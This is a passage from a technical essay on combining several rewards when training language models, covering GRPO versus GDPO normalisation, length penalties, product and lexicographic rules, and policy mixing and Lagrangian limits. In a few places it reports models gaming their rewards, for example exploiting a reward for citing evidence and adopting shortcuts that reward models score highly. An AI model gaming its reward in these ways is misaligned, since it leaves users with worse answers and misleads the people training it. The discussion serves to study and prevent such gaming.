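The 0% is for the variant that only subtracts the mean, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does. During training, its correctness reward rose about as far as GDPO's, but its format reward never improved. *GDPO* suggests that unstable training was the reason. Another reason may be that correctness covers a range of six points and format only one. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group whose responses differ only in format still produces full-sized advantages. Without the division, such a group has much less influence than one in which correctness varies by several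 points. If that is right, the model learned the format under GRPO because of the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents.

NVIDIA trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. A response earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a separate reward of 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first for GRPO and then for GDPO.

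| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 / **86.2** | **94.1** / 93.9 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| AIME | 23.1 / **29.4** | 50.2 / **53.1** | 54.6 / **56.9** |
| AMC | 64.5 / **69.0** | 83.8 / **84.0** | **85.2** / 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 / **44.0** | 53.2 / **53.8** | **52.4** / 51.9 |
| Olympiad | 44.3 / **46.6** | **60.2** / 59.7 | 66.8 / **67.5** |

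GDPO was ahead in ten of the fifteen comparisons, level in one and behind in four. It also produced fewer answers over the length limit in all fifteen. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for mathematics, so I would not draw conclusions from gaps of half a point, though the AIME gaps are larger. However, every model scored lower on AIME after training with either method than it had before.

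### Cutting the weight on length

Since short answers were costing accuracy on hard problems, the natural response is to lower the weight on length. NVIDIA tried this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. These are the AIME results:

| Weight on length | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
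| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before training, the model exceeded the limit on 85.6% of its AIME answers. Halving the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changed the violation rate after training by less than a percentage point, and not in a consistent direction. Violations clearly increased only at 0.25, and even then they were rare. The weight did have some effect, since accuracy under GRPO rose slightly as the weight fell.

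*GDPO* attributes this to a difference in difficulty between the rewards. A model can earn the length reward on any problem by stopping early, but it must solve the problem to earn the correctness reward. With the 1.5B model, both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Once a model stops writing long answers, it may no longer learn when they would help.

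With a weight of $w$ on length, going over the limit raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $w$. This is impossible at $w = 1$. At 0.5 the extra reasoning must add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 more than 25. Extra reasoning helps that much on few problems. With equal weights, GDPO removed almost all the violations on AIME and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, or roughly 0.03 of a correct answer for each answer brought within the limit. The original model's longer answers would therefore earn more reward than GDPO's only if the weight on length were below about 0.03.

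Much of the reason violations barely changed across the sweep is therefore the way the reward is written. Under GRPO, the weight cancels in groups where only length varies, which may contribute. But this can't be the main cause, because GDPO keeps the weight in those groups and its violations barely changed either.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Changing the reward works better than reducing the weight. The *conditioned* length reward gives a bonus of $w$ for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. A short correct answer receives $1 + w$, a long correct answer receives 1, and a wrong answer receives 0 whatever its length.

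A model might solve a hard problem 5% of the time within the length limit and 30% of the time beyond it. Under the original reward, short answers average $0.05 + w$ and long ones 0.30, so the model should keep to the limit at any weight above 0.25. Under the conditioned reward, short answers average $0.05(1+w)$, which is at most 0.10 for any weight up to 1, so long answers earn more. If the model solves a problem equally often either way, short answers still earn more.

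NVIDIA repeated the sweep on the 7B model with the conditioned reward. On AIME:

| Weight on length | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With a weight of 1.0, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with 53.1% under the original length reward and 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 4.9%. At the same weight, GRPO's average accuracy stayed at 68.3%, while its share of overly long answers rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. GRPO reached 70.6% with a weight of 0.25, but a fifth of its answers were too long.

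The weight on length also has a clearer effect now, at least under GRPO, where each cut in the weight increased violations. Under GDPO on AIME, the cut from 1.0 to 0.75 more than doubled violations without improving accuracy, and later cuts had little effect.

The conditioned model also allows a rough check on the first sweep. On AIME, it is 4.6 points more accurate than the GDPO model trained on the original reward at equal weights, but it has 12.1 points more violations. The original reward would therefore rank it higher only with a weight on length below $4.6/12.1 = 0.38$. This threshold falls between 0.5, where violations had hardly changed, and 0.25, where they did change. It is approximate because AIME is a small test and these are apparently single runs, but it fits the view that the first three weights were too high for what the designers wanted.

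Coding experiments with the 7B model used the conditioned reward from the start, along with a reward for the share of tests passed. The model trained with GDPO passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with answers of similar length. When NVIDIA added a third reward for code that runs without errors, this advantage mostly disappeared. The GDPO model then passed fewer tests on two benchmarks, the same number on one and more on one, but it had fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers on all four.

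### An exchange rate that depends on the spread

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation has a price. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect gives reward $k$ a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt, where $\sigma_k$ is the reward's standard deviation among the sampled responses. To make up for losing one unit of $r_1$, a response must therefore gain

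$$\frac{w_1/\sigma_1}{w_2/\sigma_2} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}$$

units of $r_2$. The designer chooses the first fraction. The second depends on what the model happened to sample.

Suppose two responses are right and score 0.50 for brevity, and two are wrong and score 0.52. With equal weights, the totals are 1.50 and 0.52, and GRPO strongly favours the right answers. GDPO gives the right answers +0.87 for correctness and −0.87 for brevity, and the wrong answers the reverse, so all four advantages are zero before the batch step. A difference of 0.02 in brevity has cancelled the difference in correctness. On another prompt, where the right answers score 0.1 for brevity and the wrong ones 0.9, a difference of 0.8 has the same effect.

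Olaleye and colleagues use a length reward that lies between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every response that passes a basic check. When all four responses in a group pass, GDPO scales these small differences up to the same size as large ones, which may amount to training on noise.

Yes-or-no rewards are safer because their spread varies less. In a group of four, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the responses receive the same reward. In a group of 16, it ranges from 0.25, when one response's reward differs from the rest, to 0.52, when the rewards split evenly. The effective weight on length in the larger group is therefore about twice as large when one response breaks the limit as when half of them do. This extra weight on rare violations may be part of the reason GDPO kept violations so low in the mathematics experiments.

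Whether this is a fault depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. If they state how much one score is worth relative to another, such as staying within 4,000 tokens being worth 0.25 of a correct answer, then adding the scores before normalising, as GRPO does, is closer to the designer's intention. If the scores come from reward models with arbitrary scales, their raw values had no meaningful ratio to preserve, and normalising each score separately at least prevents the most variable one from dominating the total. A designer who normalises separately must apply the weights afterwards, because multiplying a raw reward by ten before normalising has no effect.

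Tests by other groups have had mixed results. The most favourable to separate normalisation comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images with rewards for precision, coverage and good writing. On a benchmark of correctness and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 38.0 after training on the summed reward and 52.0 after training with separate normalisation. In the coding tests in *CorrGRPO*, Hu and colleagues found that GRPO and GDPO had average pass rates within 0.2 points of each other for three model sizes, and that GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools. With two rewards, its accuracy on new prompts was 0.479 with GRPO and 0.474 with GDPO. With three, it was 0.397 with GRPO and 0.446 with GDPO. With four, GRPO was very slightly ahead.

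In *DVAO*, which proposes a competing method, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for GDPO. They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. With GDPO, the models met the length limit almost every time, but average accuracy fell from 26% to 13% for one and from 33% to 15% for the other. Training on the summed reward gave 39% and 46%. Normalising the rewards separately without GDPO's batch step gave 39% and 45%, so separate normalisation alone doesn't explain the failure. In their tool-calling tests, GDPO beat the summed reward by nearly two points. When they varied the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, GDPO's results fluctuated without a clear pattern.

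Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, got better results with a model that generates several tokens at once. Normalising its accuracy and speed rewards separately reduced near-ties between advantages and made training steadier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training logs, reports four failed variants of GDPO and attributes most of the trouble to auxiliary rewards diluting the signal for correctness. That diagnosis is uncertain, because one of the four ran out of memory and another was unstable. Still, the paper recommends making auxiliary rewards conditional on a correct answer, which is also NVIDIA's remedy for length.

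## Combining rewards by a rule other than a weighted sum

The conditioned length reward multiplies the length bonus by correctness, so a short answer earns the bonus only if it is correct. Several other fixed rules can also express preferences that a weighted sum can't.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a lock without the key, and reward models score four possible responses for helpfulness and safety. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

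| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, equal weights | Product | Minimum | Chebyshev distance (lowest wins) | Safety up to 0.9, then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2, then 1.0 |
| Trimmed instructions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.5** | 0.35 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| General principles | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | **0.28** | 0.4 | **0.21** | 0.7, then 0.4 |
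| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.27 | **0.9, then 0.1** |

Under a weighted sum, the full instructions score highest if helpfulness has more than about 47% of the weight, and the refusal scores highest if it has less. The other two responses never score highest because, when the two rewards are plotted against each other, they fall below the line between the full instructions and the refusal. With equal weights, the general principles and the refusal tie at 0.55, so training treats them alike. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "profile aliasing". Ye and colleagues criticized GRPO for the same problem.

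### Four rules

The product rule is

$$R = r_1^{w_1}\, r_2^{w_2} \cdots r_n^{w_n},$$

with every exponent equal to 1 in the table. Doubling one score then makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero. The scale of each score is irrelevant: if one reward model gives numbers ten times as large, every product grows tenfold and the order stays the same. The position of zero matters a great deal, though. NVIDIA's tool-calling experiments scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. Multiplying those numbers as they stand would give a badly wrong call −3 in the right format and 0 in the wrong one.

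The minimum rule, $R = \min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, counts only the worst score. It favours the trimmed instructions, which have no score below 0.5. The rule makes sense only if the scores share a scale. It also ignores improvements in the other scores, so a response at (0.5, 0.9) would tie with the trimmed instructions even though it dominates them.

Chebyshev distance starts from an ideal point $z$, usually the best conceivable score on each objective. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, give the formula as

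$$D = \max_i\, w_i\,|r_i - z_i|,$$

and the response with the smallest $D$ wins. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, this gives the same order as the minimum. The table uses weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, which favour the general principles. According to Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Van Moffaert and colleagues brought the rule into reinforcement learning in 2013. It remains in use: Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, apply a smoothed version to simulated city planning, where some of the Pareto fronts have dents.

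The last rule takes objectives in order of priority, each up to a threshold. Gábor and colleagues introduced it in 1998 under the name *thresholded lexicographic ordering*. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, writes the capped score as

$$\tilde r_i = \min(r_i,\, t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the threshold for objective $i$ and the last objective has no cap. The program compares responses on the first capped score and moves to the next objective only if they tie. With a safety threshold of 0.9, the refusal wins because no other response reaches it. At 0.7 the general principles win, at 0.5 the trimmed instructions, and at 0.2 the full instructions. A designer can therefore get any of the four by moving one number, and that number has a plain meaning.

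### What goes wrong over several steps

Unlike a weighted sum, these rules can give different results depending on whether the program applies them at every step or once at the end. If an agent earns (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, taking the minimum at each step gives 0 + 0 = 0, but the minimum of the two objectives' totals is 1.

This causes trouble for Q-learning and similar algorithms, which estimate values one step at a time. Including the rewards collected so far in the state helps, as in the earlier example of an agent that must keep its two totals balanced. But it isn't enough when chance affects what happens next and the designer cares about averages.

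Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate the failure in their Space Traders example, which asks for the fastest round trip with at least an 88% chance of success. These are the ship's options for the journey home:

| Route home | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleporter | 85% | 0 |

The ship earns its success reward only when it gets back, so on reaching the other planet it has earned nothing towards the 88% threshold, whichever route it took. The learner therefore applies the threshold to the journey home alone. It picks the direct route home, which meets the threshold and is faster than the safe one. With that choice fixed, the whole trip succeeds 90% of the time if the ship takes the safe route out, 81% if it flies direct and 76.5% if it teleports, so only the safe route out meets the threshold. The learner therefore goes out by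 the safe route and returns by the direct one, which takes 19.9 units of time on average. The best deterministic policy, which goes out by the direct route and returns by the safe one, succeeds just as often and takes 14.5.

So the thresholded method, which is meant to reach outcomes that weighted sums miss, has produced a dominated outcome. Space Traders meets both of Dornheim's conditions for using the method: episodes must end, and any reward with a threshold must arrive only at the end.

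In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), Ding, Vamplew and colleagues ran each method 20 times on this task, training for 20,000 episodes per run.

| Method | Runs that ended with the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|
| Standard learner | 1 of 20 |
| Standard learner, learning rate falling to zero | 0 of 20 |
| Reward of −1 for each failure | 10 of 20 |
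| Reward of −1 for each failure, learning rate falling to zero | 20 of 20 |
| Reward of −1 for each failure, with an extra state before the pirates can strike | 0 of 20 |
| Learner that also tracks average returns in other episodes | 15 of 20 |

The standard learner's one success was luck, because its value estimates were noisy. A threshold magnifies noise, since a small error can move an option from just below 88% to just above it. Two runs settled on a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time. Lowering the learning rate removed the noise, and all 20 runs then learned the dominated policy.

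The penalty for failure worked because it recorded the risk of the first leg before the ship chose its route home. It stopped working when one extra state was added between the decision to fly direct and the possible failure. Ding's thesis also tests letting the learner commit to a complete route at the start. This solves the problem, but larger tasks soon have too many complete routes to manage.

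The trouble comes more from the threshold than from the priority order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a form of Q-learning converges when the order is strict, so that the second objective only decides among actions that are (almost) equally good on the first. Each objective is then maximised in the ordinary way within the choices left by the one before. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the thresholded version lacks the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning. However, designers rarely want strict priority, since it would accept any delay for the smallest gain in safety.

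Methods that adjust a whole policy from the scores of complete episodes, such as GRPO, don't make this local mistake.

### Language model rewards since 2023

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for *Llama 2* (2023), and switched between them instead of adding them:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } r_{\text{safety}} < 0.15,\\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

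It then rescaled the result before subtracting the KL penalty. On Meta's test set, the threshold of 0.15 flagged 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

Under this rule, the winning reply to the lock question depends on whether the prompt is tagged. Without a tag, the full instructions win with a score of 1.0 because their safety score just clears the threshold. With a tag, helpfulness is ignored and the refusal wins. The combined score also jumps at the threshold. For a very helpful reply to an untagged prompt, it goes from 0.14 to nearly 1 as the safety score rises from 0.14 to 0.15.

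Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept the sum but changed what goes into it. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the difference between two rewards gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The researchers call a response "good" on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The probability of this is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

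$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

One response might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Measured from the reference, the raw rewards are 2.20 and 2.20 for the first response and −0.20 and 4.60 for the second. Both pairs add up to about 4.39, so a plain sum scores the responses equally. But the first has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, and the second has a 45% chance. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the transformed reward multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 1.8.

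The transformation also gives almost no extra reward for improving an already good score. Raising a response's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the probability of producing it by 10 under the raw reward and by 1.01 under the transformed one. This reduces the incentive to reach extreme scores, where reward models are least reliable. In tests with one reward at a time, the transformed reward produced fewer of the shortcuts that reward models score highly, such as turning answers into lists or telling the user to see a therapist or a lawyer.

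Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and compared their rule with a weighted sum at the best of nine settings. Their rule did better at every distance from the starting model. The test counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. This is close to what the transformed reward encourages, but not what a weighted sum encourages, so the result is good evidence that the rule works as designed and weaker evidence that users would prefer its responses. The rule has no weights, but its reference values need tuning in a similar way, since a lower reference for one property makes the reward for that property level off sooner.

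For GPT-5, OpenAI scored each response to a safety-related prompt from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and used the product of the two scores as the reward (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Unlike Llama 2's rule on a tagged prompt, the product therefore gives a helpful refusal a higher reward than an equally safe but unhelpful one.

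In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the new training made a model safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, about equally safe on other prompts, and more helpful. The two models also differed in their supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the rewards. Multiplication also doesn't enforce a safety limit, although the paper uses the phrase "strictly adhering" to safety constraints. A borderline response with safety 0.6 and helpfulness 1.0 scores 0.60, higher than the 0.50 for a fully compliant response with helpfulness 0.5.

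The same issue arises with *rubrics*, checklists that a judge model applies to each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted sum of the items with a single overall score from the judge. The overall score avoids choosing weights but hides how the judge trades one item against another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical item by meeting easy ones. If the critical item has weight 3 and four easy ones have weight 1 each, a response that meets only the easy ones gets 4/7, and one that meets only the critical item gets 3/7. To address this, the paper groups items that must all hold and scores each group as one item.

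*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a gate, which is 0 if the response fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more, and 1 otherwise. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives a dimension a penalty score when the agent breaks a strict criterion, but still combines the dimensions in a weighted sum, so good scores on other dimensions can offset the penalty. For tasks with many turns, *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) counts lower-priority rewards only once the higher-priority ones are positive.

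*What Broke & Why* describes an agent that was rewarded for grounding its answer in evidence even when the answer was wrong, and the model exploited this thoroughly. A gate is meant to prevent such exploitation, but it also removes partial credit. If every response in a GRPO group fails the gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

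Under all these rules, the designer must settle the trade-off before training. With a weighted sum and a KL penalty, the designer can choose the weights afterwards.

For a given prompt, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

over the probabilities $\pi(y)$ of the possible responses $y$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't bring any gain, so the expression in brackets must have the same value for every response. Solving for $\pi$ gives

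$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, with weights that also add up to 1. The reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then equals the product of its own powers $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{w_k}$, and the formula splits into one factor per reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \prod_k \Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_k(y)/\beta}\Big]^{w_k} \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

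Each $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone. A developer can therefore train one policy per reward and produce the best policy for any weights by multiplying. (If the weights don't add up to 1, dividing them and $\beta$ by their total leaves the best policy unchanged.)

Suppose a policy trained for helpfulness gives full instructions, general principles and a refusal with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the probabilities for a policy trained for safety are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. With equal weights, the product of the two policies gives 0.29, 0.45 and 0.26. Choosing between the policies by coin toss would give 0.38, 0.30 and 0.33. The product favours general principles, the response that is moderately likely under both policies.

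Multiplying policies makes the weights easy to change, but the resulting policy is still the best one for a weighted sum, so the method doesn't produce any outcome that a weighted sum couldn't.

*Rewarded soups* (2023), the forerunner of this approach, fine-tunes copies of one model on different rewards and then averages their parameters in proportions the user chooses. The derivation above applies to multiplying probabilities, so it doesn't cover averaging parameters.

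### PRISM

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the product directly. Its method, PRISM, trains one policy per reward, plus a negative policy trained to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the model follows. To choose each token of a response, PRISM adds up the reward policies' scores, using the chosen weights, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores.

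This only approximates the product over complete responses, because the program rescales the combined probabilities at every token so that they add up to 1. The scaling factor depends on the text so far. Two policies might both give an opening high probability, while every continuation that is likely under one is unlikely under the other. The exact product would make that opening unlikely, but PRISM may well generate it.

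Liang and colleagues trained three models to answer multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for the right answer and another for the right format. They compared PRISM with GRPO on the sum of the rewards, GRPO on their product, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Each score below is the average of three percentages (correct format, correct answer, and both together) over two benchmarks, ScienceQA and GPQA.

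| Base model | Before training | Sum | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 16.1 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | **62.7** |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 26.8 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | **65.9** |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | **69.3** |

The paper lists 71.3 for PRISM on the middle model, but the percentages it reports average to 65.9 when calculated the same way as every other entry. With the corrected average, PRISM's lead on that model falls from 8.0 points to 2.6.

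PRISM's large gain on the DeepSeek model is mostly in format. On GPQA, PRISM got the format right 81% of the time, compared with 17% for the sum, and the answer right 33% of the time, compared with 29%. Every method lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GPQA from its level before training, and PRISM's lead of 0.6 points there is too small to mean much.

The product scored 3 points higher than the sum on the DeepSeek model, but 8.9 and 1.2 points lower on the others. With two yes-or-no rewards, a product rewards only responses that meet both requirements, so a right answer in the wrong format gets no more reward than a wrong one. This lack of partial credit may explain the losses, but it doesn't explain the gain, because the DeepSeek model never produced the right format in testing before training and should have been hurt most. When Liang and colleagues trained a model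 on continuous scores for helpfulness and safety, the sum and the product gave almost identical results, and PRISM scored slightly higher than both.

They also changed the weights after training, on a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness, format and length of reasoning. Each time, raising one policy's weight from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on the measure that matched that policy. When asked to buy two cinema tickets, the model bought them if correctness had the largest weight, but if format did, it made a well-formatted call to a tool that looks up showtimes instead.

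Running several policies at once takes more computation and memory with each added reward. Because the program processes them in parallel, the time per response rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds with three rewards, the most that Liang and colleagues tried.

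## Setting a limit instead of a weight

Designers often know how much harm or length they will tolerate before they know how much helpfulness or accuracy they would give up to reduce it. A company may want its chatbot to be as helpful as possible while average harm stays below a threshold, or as accurate as possible with answers that average at most 2,000 tokens. To write either goal as a weighted sum, the designer has to choose a weight for harm or length. If the designer sets a limit instead, the training program can search for a weight that meets it.

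### Where the multiplier comes from

Let $H(\pi)$ be the average helpfulness of a policy $\pi$, $C(\pi)$ its average harm and $d$ the limit on harm. The designer wants to

$$\text{maximise } H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

The *Lagrangian* combines the two parts in one formula, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ on the violation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = H(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

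Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make this objective as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower the objective without bound by raising $\lambda$. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $H(\pi)$. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the most helpful one within the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bounded set of multipliers is enough for the opponent if the set contains the right one and some policy stays strictly below the limit.

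In training, the program alternates between two steps. It holds $\lambda$ fixed and trains the policy on the reward $h - \lambda c$, where $h$ and $c$ are the helpfulness and harm of a single response. Then it moves $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(C(\pi)-d)$, so with a step size of $\eta$ the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

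The multiplier rises while average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under, but never below zero.

At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum, with weight 1 on helpfulness and $-\lambda$ on harm. Setting a limit therefore doesn't make any outcome achievable that fixed weights can't achieve. Because policies can be random, the set of achievable average outcomes is convex, so some fixed $\lambda$ makes the desired policy optimal, but finding that value is difficult.

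### Two responses and a harm limit of 1

Suppose a model can give response A, with helpfulness 10 and harm 4, or response B, with helpfulness 6 and harm 0, and its average harm must be at most 1. If the model gives A with probability $p$, its average helpfulness is $6 + 4p$ and its average harm is $4p$, so the best policy gives A a quarter of the time and has an average helpfulness of 7.

Under the weighted sum, A is worth $10 - 4\lambda$ and B is worth 6.

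| Multiplier | Value of A | Value of B | Best policy | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | Always A | 4 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6 | Any mixture | Anything from 0 to 4 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | Always B | 0 |

The right multiplier is 1, but a designer who fixed it there might still get the wrong policy, because at that value all mixtures score equally.

The multiplier also measures how much helpfulness the model would gain from a looser limit. If the harm limit were 2 instead of 1, the model could give A half the time, and average helpfulness would rise from 7 to 8. That is one more unit of helpfulness for one more unit of harm, the exchange rate given by $\lambda = 1$. So a designer who sets a limit still ends up with an exchange rate, and can judge it at the end of training just as Knox and colleagues judged the published driving rewards.

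As in the earlier example with two responses, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ removes the indifference. The best policy then gives A with odds of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathrm{A})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathrm{B})}\; e^{(4-4\lambda)/\beta}$$

to one. Meeting the limit exactly takes odds of one to three. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, this means

$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{\beta \ln 3}{4},$$

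or about 1.27 when $\beta = 1$ and about 1.03 when $\beta = 0.1$. The answer changes again with the reference model or the scores:

| KL strength | Share of A in the reference model | Helpfulness of A | Fixed multiplier that meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 1.77 |

Every row has a suitable fixed weight. But suppose a team finds 1.27 by trial and error and reuses it on a model that starts out giving A 90% of the time. After training, that model will give A 75% of the time, and its average harm will be 3. The team could calculate the right weight here because there are only two possible responses, but a real language model has too many, and nobody knows their scores before training.

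### From the KL penalty to harm

The adaptive KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* works in much the same way. OpenAI's researchers introduced it because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. The rule is

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

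If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 12, the relative error is 0.5. The program clips it to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%, a rate at which $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates. Because the rule multiplies $\beta$ instead of adding to it, $\beta$ never reaches zero. The program also lowers $\beta$ when the divergence is below the target, which lets the divergence rise back toward it. A true multiplier for an upper limit would drop to zero if the model stayed close to the reference without any penalty.

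Dai and colleagues applied the idea to harm in 2023 in Safe RLHF. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the *cost model*, to score harm, where a positive score means unsafe. PPO then maximises average helpfulness with a limit of zero on average cost, and the program updates the multiplier along with the policy.

### Limits on length

Length is an easier thing to limit than harm, because a program can count tokens without error. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise accuracy with a limit $B$ on the average number of tokens. A response of length $L$ earns

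$$r - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After each batch, with average length $\bar L$, the multiplier changes by $\eta(\bar L/B - 1)$. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.05, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.95.

This departs from the derivation, which would apply the penalty to $(L-B)/B$ even when that is negative and so reward every token saved below the budget. When Liu and colleagues tried the derived version on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens, average length fell below 10 tokens and accuracy fell from 40% to 8% before the model recovered. GRPO may have made the collapse worse, because the multiplier cancels in any group whose answers are all wrong.

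Liu and colleagues prove that the one-sided version loses at most $B/L_{\max}$ in accuracy, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and their cap of 4,000, the bound is 50 percentage points. They call the bound conservative, and the measured losses are far smaller. With that budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.1% to 50.3%, while its answers shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462.

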